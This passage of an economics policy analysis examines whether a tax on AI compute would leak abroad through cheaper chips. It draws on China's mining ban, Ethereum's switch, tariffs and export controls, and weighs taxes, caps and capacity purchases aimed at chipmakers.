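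The main lesson for a compute tax is that lower chip prices would not help all untaxed developers equally. A developer in France or Japan would get the full benefit, but a Chinese developer could legally get almost none unless prices fell for the few chips that both the American and Chinese governments allow. Cheaper American chips would also do little for Chinese companies that are moving to domestic ones. 方 reports that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are shifting their 2027 hardware budgets toward domestic chips.

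### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin miners use specialised chips to guess answers to a mathematical puzzle, competing for newly created coins. In early 2021 China had almost half of the world's mining. On 21 May a committee of its State Council promised a crackdown, and in June one province after another ordered mines to close.

Worldwide mining computation fell by about half between mid-May and early July, then returned to its pre-ban level by December. By a crude measure, that is a leakage rate of 100 percent within seven months.

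Used machines became much cheaper in June as Chinese owners tried to sell. Bitmain, the largest maker, suspended sales of machines for immediate delivery to avoid pushing prices down further. This shows that a dominant seller can withhold supply when demand drops, but the effect was limited because Bitmain could not stop its past customers from selling.

Many machines went to the United States and Kazakhstan. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates each country's share from miners' internet addresses. By its estimates, the American share rose from 17 percent in April to 35 percent in August, and Kazakhstan's from 8 to 18 percent. Much of the increase came from the loss of China's 46 percent, which would have raised the American share to 31 percent even with no new machines. The recovery in the world total is better evidence that machines were restarting somewhere.

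Some of them were starting up again in China. By September, China's share of world mining was back to about a fifth, according to the Cambridge estimates, as operators hid their location or connected to the grid unofficially. That part of the recovery was evasion within China, which looks like leakage only if one assumes that the ban stopped mining there.

### Why mining leaks more than AI would

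Bitcoin's design gives miners outside China a reason to expand that has nothing to do with cheaper machines. The network pays out a fixed number of coins, about 900 a day in 2021, however much computation miners supply. A miner's daily income per unit of computation is therefore

900 × price of a bitcoin / total computation

If 44 percent of the computation disappears, each remaining machine earns 79 percent more coins (1/0.56). The adjustment takes a few weeks because the network resets the puzzle's difficulty about every two weeks. With the bitcoin price and running costs unchanged, miners elsewhere would want to add machines until the total recovered. The network's rules therefore nearly guarantee full leakage in the long run, even if machine prices never change.

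AI has no effect as strong as this one. If developers in California switched off their chips, a developer in Paris would not earn 79 percent more per chip as a result. It might win some of their customers, but that is relocation, which is separate from the price channel. The mining ban therefore overstates how much the price channel alone would raise AI computing abroad.

The bitcoin price also makes the result harder to interpret. It fell by about 40 percent between early May and early July, which roughly cancelled the gain from having fewer rivals. Miners then earned about as many dollars per machine as before the ban, yet used machines were much cheaper. Forced sales and pessimism about bitcoin explain some of the drop in machine prices. Another likely reason is that buyers had nowhere to plug the machines in. The bitcoin price then doubled by November, and machines that miners had ordered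 long before the ban kept arriving. Both would have raised world mining even without the ban, so nobody can say how much of the recovery the ban caused.

Miners took months to find space and electricity. Kazakhstan took in so many machines that its grid ran short of power, and the authorities cut miners off in early 2022. A mining machine is about the easiest computer to move, since it needs only cheap power, a fan and a slow internet connection. A used AI server also needs fast networking, and often liquid cooling, to be much use for training.

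Owners of AI chips also have less freedom to sell. American export law still applies to a used B200, so its owner can sell it to a Dutch company but not a Chinese one, and since November would need an additional licence to send it to Malaysia or Brazil. Old chips still have buyers. The Shenzhen dealers in 方's account had run out of B300s and were offering H200s, H100s and even A100s, which date from 2020. If a tax on use made American owners give up their oldest chips first, those chips would still be used.

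### Ethereum's switch away from mining

Until 15 September 2022, miners of Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, used ordinary graphics cards. That summer they earned roughly $20 million a day. On 15 September, Ethereum replaced mining with a system in which owners of the currency secure the network by depositing coins. The next largest currency that suited the same cards, Ethereum Classic, paid miners less than $1 million a day. Computation on it jumped within hours of the switch, but it paid far too little to support all of Ethereum's former miners, and most of the cards stopped mining.

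Graphics cards that sold for far more than their list price at the start of 2022 were selling at or below it by the autumn. Most of the fall came before Ethereum's switch away from mining on 15 September. Ethereum's developers had been promising the switch for years, so a miner buying a card in spring 2022 knew that it might have only months to pay for itself. The price of ether also fell by almost 80 percent between November 2021 and June 2022. Sales of home computers slumped as the pandemic eased, and Nvidia announced a faster generation of cards five days after the switch. Comparing prices in the weeks before and after the switch would miss most of its effect and confuse the rest with the effect of the new cards.

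Nvidia's response is the most relevant part, because Nvidia would also have to respond to a compute tax. Its revenue from gaming products, which included cards that miners bought, fell from $3.6 billion in the quarter ending in May 2022 to $1.6 billion in the quarter ending in October. It gave distributors discounts so they could cut prices, and for several months it deliberately shipped them fewer cards than consumers were buying. It also took a charge of about $1.3 billion, mostly for inventory and supply orders it no longer expected to use.

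So Nvidia cut both price and quantity, and it accepted a large loss instead of selling everything at whatever price buyers would pay. This is evidence against a supply elasticity of zero when demand falls sharply. But cards were already plentiful, and the drop in demand was many times what a 20 percent tax would cause.

The switch ended Ethereum mining in every country at once, so it can't show leakage itself, but it does show that freed chips go to their next best use. Mining cards went to video games, a much less valuable use, so their price had to fall a long way. An AI chip that an American developer gives up would be worth nearly as much to a foreign one, so a smaller fall in price would be enough to move it.

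### Who pays tariffs

Economists have repeatedly measured how much foreign sellers cut their prices in response to recent American tariffs. Amiti, Redding and Weinstein (2019), in *The Impact of the 2018 Tariffs on Prices and Welfare*, found that prices before duty barely changed, so Americans paid almost the whole tariff. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that Americans bore nearly 90 percent of the 2025 tariffs. Both results agree with Ossa and Redding's.

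High pass-through means the seller's price fell only a little, but that could be because the United States buys only a small share of most goods. Suppose it buys 15 percent of the world's supply of a typical taxed good, and all demand elasticities are 0.7. The price formula then gives the supply elasticity consistent with each measured result. The last two columns apply the same elasticity to chips, with three quarters of the market taxed.

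| Share of tariff that foreign sellers absorbed | Implied supply elasticity | Fall in chip price as a share of a compute tax | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.8 | 15% | 6% |
| 6% | 1.05 | 30% | 14% |
| 10% | 0.35 | 50% | 33% |

A study would struggle to distinguish 3 percent from 10 percent, yet the corresponding leakage rates differ by a factor of more than five. The tariff results are compatible with almost any prior belief about the price channel. The table also assumes that chip supply adjusts as easily as the supply of the average import, which is certainly wrong while factories are full.

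Steel is an exception to the general pattern. In a follow-up study a year later, Amiti, Redding and Weinstein found that foreign steelmakers were absorbing about half of the tariff. Steel mills, like chip factories, are expensive to build, and their owners prefer to keep them running. But the United States uses well under a tenth of the world's steel, so a single world price could not have fallen by close to half the tariff. The steelmakers must have cut their prices mainly for American customers, as sugar exporters apparently did a century earlier.

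A price cut limited to taxed buyers causes no leakage, as in the earlier example where Nvidia sets a separate price for each region. The tariff studies measure the price to buyers who owe the tariff, but leakage depends on the price to everyone else, so a large cut for taxed buyers would not prove that the price channel is strong.

### The tariff that almost taxed compute

American tariffs could have provided direct evidence on AI chips, but the government exempted nearly all of them. The duty of January 2026 covers chips such as the H200 and MI325X but not those imported for American data centres (Supply Chain Dive). *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao 2026) reports that importers brought in $143 billion of processing units in the first half of the year and paid little or no duty on them. For now, the duty falls mostly on chips bound for China.

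A government review that might end the exemption was due on 1 July but had still not appeared in late August (Stan 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). In October the industry group CCIA estimated that extending the tariffs to data-centre chips and servers would cost the United States about $180 billion a year (*Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers*, 2026).

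Forecasts of a tariff's effect on prices depend heavily on how much of the tariff sellers would absorb. In 2025 President Trump proposed a 100 percent tariff on semiconductors, and CSIS warned in *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States’ $3 Trillion AI Buildout* that it could raise the cost of AI servers by up to 75 percent. A rise that large is possible only if chips make up about three quarters of the cost and sellers don't lower their prices at all. If supply were fixed, demand elasticities were 0.7 and the tariff covered three quarters of the market, the seller's price would fall by 38 percent. American buyers would then pay 23 percent more for chips and about 17 percent more for servers, while buyers abroad, who don't pay the tariff, would pay 38 percent less for chips.

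The truth is probably between the two, and ending the exemption would help show where. The United States would suddenly be taxing most of the world's AI chip purchases at 25 percent. Chip prices and new rental contracts in Europe and Japan over the following months would be far better evidence on the price channel than anything now available, though researchers would still have to allow for rapid growth in demand.

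### Which episode is closest

Whether there was slack in supply explains a good deal of the difference between the episodes.

| Episode | State of supply | Price for buyers elsewhere | Use elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on AI chips | Spare cloud capacity until late 2025, full factories in 2026 | No fall that can be traced to the controls | One H20 sale of $650 million, and some factory capacity moved to other chips |
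| Chinese mining ban | Stock of machines nearly fixed for several months | Used machines fell sharply | World total recovered in seven months |
| Ethereum's switch | Glut of new and used cards | Fell to list price or below | No untaxed region; many cards went to gamers |
| Tariffs of 2018–19 and 2025–26 | Room to adjust output of most goods | Not measured directly | Not measured |

The export controls involve the same product, seller and factories that a compute tax would affect. But they banned sales outright to one region that bought far less than the United States does, and demand elsewhere was growing so fast that it would have hidden almost any effect. They are most useful for judging which foreign buyers could benefit from a lower price.

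Of these shocks, the mining ban is most like a compute tax, at least one on the use of chips in the taxed region's data centres. One government acted alone, and its country had the largest share of the world's mining computation. Owners could sell their existing machines abroad, where buyers were short of power and buildings, as foreign AI developers are now. Used machines became cheaper within weeks, and most of the lost computation had resumed within months.

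A compute tax would almost certainly leak less than that. A 20 percent tax would leave most chips profitable where they are, whereas the ban forced Chinese owners to move their machines, sell them or break the law. Foreign AI developers would not be splitting a fixed reward with the Americans who cut back, and the law would keep some of the largest potential buyers out of the market. The comparison is even weaker for a tax on buying new chips, because no used machines would come up for sale and the outcome would depend on what Nvidia and its suppliers did with their factories.

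## Whether taxing chip supply would offset the price fall

A border adjustment on AI services from data centres abroad would make relocation less attractive, but chips would still get cheaper for foreign developers. A developer in Paris with only French customers, for instance, would not pay it.

In the earlier example with fixed supply, a 20 percent tax lowers the chip price by 15 percent, and companies abroad install 26,250 more chips. Suppose that a fifth of the 250,000 chips they bought before the tax serve customers in the taxed region. A border adjustment makes the owners of those 50,000 chips pay the tax, so the chip price falls by 16 percent instead. Those owners install 1,400 fewer chips than before the tax, but companies abroad that serve other markets install 22,400 more, compared with 21,000 more without the border adjustment. World purchases stay at a million in both cases because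 supply is fixed.

Border adjustments removed only about a third of leakage in EMF 29, and they are hard to administer. Weisbach and Kortum (2023), in *Climate Change Policy in the International Context*, point out that customs officers can't tell how much carbon was emitted in making an imported car, whose parts may come from many countries. Exporters could also use clean fuel for goods bound for the taxed region and dirty fuel for everything else. AI services would raise similar problems. The computation behind an answer includes a share of the model's training, and a foreign provider could understate that share. The provider could also serve the taxed region with the model that needs the least computation and other regions with the rest.

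### Taxing users and makers together

A coalition could instead act on the world fuel price. A tax on fuel users lowers that price, while a tax on fuel producers raises it because they extract less. The higher price makes foreign users burn less fuel, but it also makes foreign producers extract more, which Weisbach and Kortum call extraction leakage. A coalition that taxes both users and producers can choose the direction and size of the price change.

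*Efficient incomplete international climate agreements* (Golombek, Hagem and Hoel, 1995) analyzes a group of countries that wants to maximize its income minus climate damage. It shows that one particular combination of the two taxes is best, and that their sum per unit of carbon should be the same for every fuel. The equivalent for chips would be a constant total tax per unit of computing power. A flat charge per chip would make buyers switch to the most powerful chips.

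The best split depends on how strongly outsiders respond to the price. Let tM be the tax on makers in the coalition and tU the tax on its users. Makers outside the coalition sell QM chips and have a supply elasticity of eM. Buyers outside it purchase QU chips and have a demand elasticity of eU. In this notation, the rule that Weisbach and Kortum give is

tM · eM · QM = tU · eU · QU

The makers' share of the total tax then has the same form as the leakage rate, but counts only makers outside the coalition:

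eU·QU / (eU·QU + eM·QM)

If outside makers respond strongly to price, most of the tax should fall on users, because taxing makers would bring in a lot of new supply from elsewhere. If outside buyers respond strongly, most of it should fall on makers. Kortum and Weisbach find that if outside supply is completely fixed, the whole tax should fall on producers, and the coalition then achieves the same result as a worldwide agreement.

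Splitting the tax between users and producers could bring a large gain. Weisbach and Kortum simulated a carbon policy for the OECD countries that costs them 4 percent of their consumption. A tax on fuel use alone cut world emissions by about 7 percent, and adding border adjustments raised that to 9.5 percent. Taxing both use and extraction cut emissions by 15 percent. They assumed that foreign fuel supply responds little to price, so the best combination put much of the tax on producers and raised the world price.

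A carbon tax split between extraction and use would also be fairly easy to collect, because the government wouldn't have to measure the carbon emitted in making goods such as cars. To tax extraction at $40 a tonne and use at $60, it would charge $100 a tonne at extraction, charge $60 on imported fuel and refund $60 on exported fuel. Fuel extracted and burned at home would bear the full $100, and exported fuel would bear $40.

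### Who could tax the makers

Chip supply is concentrated in a few countries. Suppose the United States, Taiwan and South Korea form a coalition whose makers supply 90 percent of AI chips, while a quarter of purchases remain outside the taxed region. With a supply elasticity of 1 for all makers and a demand elasticity of 0.7 for all buyers, the rule puts 64 percent of the tax on makers. The table compares this split with the two simpler taxes. Each of the three totals 20 percent of the original chip price.

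| Who owes the tax | World chip price | Purchases in the untaxed region | Output of outside makers | World purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the taxed region | −6.2% | +10,809 | −6,176 | −61,765 |
| Makers in the coalition | +10.6% | −18,529 | +10,588 | −74,118 |
| Both, with 64% on makers | +4.5% | −7,861 | +4,492 | −69,626 |

The tax on makers reduces world purchases most. For the same reduction, however, the split costs buyers and makers together about 7 percent less than the tax on makers and about a quarter less than the tax on users.

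A charge on Nvidia's sales alone would lead some customers to switch to AMD's or Google's chips. Charging TSMC for every AI chip it packages, or the three memory makers for every stack of high-bandwidth memory, would affect nearly all AI chip designers. Since the charge would apply wherever the buyer is, it would work much like a worldwide compute tax.

The U.S. government can tax American chip designers, but taxing chips at the factory would require Taiwan's consent, and taxing most of the memory would require South Korea's. Those two governments might favor these taxes if they could keep the revenue, but the United States would probably want to collect it itself.

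American proposals don't yet distinguish these effects. Ramzanali lists "AI chip tariff or export fee" as a single option, but a tariff makes chips cheaper for foreign buyers and an export fee makes them more expensive. Charging both at the same rate would tax American and foreign buyers alike. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the 25 percent charge on chips for China is levied as an import duty.

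### When factories are full

All of this assumes that makers produce fewer chips when they earn less per chip. While supply is fixed, a $6,000 charge on every chip, wherever it is made, would work like the worldwide tax described earlier, reducing makers' profits but not computation.

The charge also would not offset the price fall from a tax on users, because makers would still want to sell all their chips and would still have to accept a 15 percent lower price. A worldwide cap on output would offset it. If taxed buyers have to pay the full 20 percent more, they buy 105,000 fewer chips, so a cap of 895,000 chips keeps the price at $30,000.

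| Policy with fixed supply | Price abroad | Purchases in the taxed region | Purchases in the untaxed region | World purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% tax on users | −15% | −26,250 | +26,250 | 0 |
| $6,000 charge on makers everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | −15% | −26,250 | +26,250 | 0 |
| 20% tax on users and a cap of 895,000 chips | 0 | −105,000 | 0 | −105,000 |

Chip makers might support the cap if they expected the tax on users anyway. With running costs of $7,500 per chip, they earn $18 billion a year under the tax alone and about $20.1 billion under the tax and cap together, because avoiding the price cut more than makes up for selling fewer chips. Governments could take some of that gain by auctioning permits to produce.

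In the carbon models, taxes and quotas can achieve the same result because each extra unit of fuel costs a little more to extract than the last, so some tax rate will produce any quantity the government wants. A chip factory running at capacity is different because its last chip costs far less to make than it sells for. Price-taking makers in the example would therefore keep producing at capacity until the charge exceeded $22,500.

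A seller with Nvidia's power over prices would cut output sooner. In the earlier case with a single seller and factory capacity of 850,000 chips, a worldwide charge of up to $6,750 per chip changes neither price nor output. A $9,000 charge reduces output to 800,000 and costs Nvidia $7.6 billion in profit, while a cap of 800,000 chips costs it about $0.4 billion. If Nvidia has spare factory capacity, even a small charge raises the price and reduces sales. A $6,000 charge then raises the price everywhere by $3,000 and cuts sales by 133,000 chips.

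Over several years, a charge on makers would also discourage them from building factories. With a supply elasticity of 3, within the range suggested earlier for periods beyond three years, a 20 percent charge on every maker in the world reduces purchases by about 11 percent. A cap on sales doesn't depend on that response, but it has to limit total computing power rather than the number of chips, because makers would otherwise use up their quotas on the most powerful designs. Any cap would have no effect if demand collapsed and sales fell below it.

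### Buying capacity and leaving it idle

A coalition can also reduce supply in countries that refuse to tax it. Harstad (2012), in *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy*, proposes that the coalition buy foreign fuel deposits and leave them in the ground. The best deposits to buy are those that are barely profitable. If fuel sells for $60 per unit and a deposit costs $58 per unit to extract, the owner gives up only $2 per unit by selling the right to extract it. The coalition benefits from buying at that price if burning the fuel would do it more than $2 of damage per unit.

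Once the coalition owns these deposits, foreign producers have none left that a slightly higher price would make worth extracting. The coalition can then reduce its own extraction without causing more abroad, and doesn't need a tax on users. Harstad proves that if countries keep trading deposits until no two of them could gain from another sale, the result is the same as if the whole world had adopted the best climate policy. This holds when countries can invest in green technology, when they extract over several periods, and when fuels differ in carbon content.

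The proposal is poorly suited to chip factories. First, all of the capacity is expensive to buy while chips are scarce. In the fixed-supply example, the capacity to make one chip a year earns $22,500 above running costs. Retiring enough capacity to make 105,000 chips a year would mean compensating the owners for about $2.4 billion of lost profit every year. Retiring capacity would cost much less in a glut, when some production lines barely cover their costs, but the price channel is weaker then.

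Second, companies can build more factories. Harstad concedes that the argument weakens if countries can look for new deposits, because a higher fuel price gives them more reason to search. Producers would also invest too much in lowering their extraction costs. This problem is worse with chips, because a company with money and the right machines can be fairly sure that a new factory will produce something. When the coalition takes capacity out of use, it raises the chip price and so the reward for adding capacity. Companies that expect to be bought out have another reason to build.

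Harstad suggests leasing a deposit instead of buying it when the country that sells it might later seize it back. For chips, the equivalent would be paying makers to postpone new factories. This might work for a while, since even a month's delay would noticeably reduce later sales. But the coalition would have to judge which factories companies really intended to build, because a memory maker could announce one just to collect the payment.

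The coalition could also buy chips and keep them out of use. *The Stockpile Solution* suggests this approach for fuel, where a government would buy large amounts and never use it. In the fixed-supply example, buying 105,000 chips a year at $30,000 each would keep the price from falling. This would cost $3.15 billion a year, less than the $3.87 billion that the tax on users would raise. But the purchases would support chipmakers' profits and their incentive to expand, so the coalition would have to buy more each year. It would also have to destroy the chips or persuade everyone that it would never sell or use them.

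Restricting the supply of something that rivals can't easily copy would be more promising. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. A coalition could pay ASML to deliver fewer of them, which would limit future chip factories wherever these machines are used. This would require the Netherlands' consent and would not limit existing factories.

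Paying outsiders also weakens their reason to join. In Harstad's simplest case, with identical countries, only three would join the coalition without a market in deposits, and only two if the coalition made take-it-or-leave-it offers to the others. Every country may join if the coalition has to compensate only fuel producers and demand is inelastic relative to supply. South Korea would face a similar choice between joining a coalition that limits its memory makers and waiting for an offer.

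### Foreign chip industries and retaliation

A tax on coalition chipmakers that raises the world price also encourages chipmakers outside the coalition to produce more. In the first table, when the whole tax falls on coalition makers, outside makers replace 12.5 percent of the production cut. If the outside makers' supply elasticity is 3 instead of 1, they replace 30 percent. Once outside makers have built factories and trained engineers, coalition makers may not regain their lost market share even if the coalition repeals the tax.

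China is the obvious place for this to happen, but the export controls already give Chinese chip makers a much stronger incentive to expand, so a 10.6 percent rise in the world price would add little. Buyers in Europe or the Gulf, who can get American chips now, would have a new reason to fund their own designs. They would still need a manufacturer, though, and a European designer that ordered from TSMC would pay the same charge as Nvidia.

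Countries that buy chips could also retaliate, perhaps by taxing American cloud services or restricting the equipment and materials that chip factories need. China limited exports of rare earths during its 2025 trade dispute with the United States. A coalition could make retaliation less likely by sharing the revenue. Kortum and Weisbach consider only policies that leave the rest of the world no worse off, and find that the combined taxes still do much better than conventional ones.

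Trade law also leaves the coalition some legal options. World Trade Organization rules make it risky to tax an import according to how it was made. Weisbach and Kortum therefore expect fewer problems for charges on fuel than for charges on the carbon used to make steel, because the carbon in fuel crosses the border. Chips also cross the border, where customs officers can count them. The rules generally forbid export quotas but allow export taxes, so the coalition would face less legal risk if it limited total production rather than exports and let makers sell to any country.

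Both objections are weaker if the coalition uses its cap only to prevent the price fall. Under the cap of 895,000 chips, foreign buyers pay the same $30,000 and install the same number of chips as before the tax, and rival makers get no higher price. The coalition would have to adjust the cap as demand changed, and it could easily misjudge how many chips taxed buyers would have bought. A cap set too low would raise prices and benefit rivals, while one set too high would let some of the leakage return.
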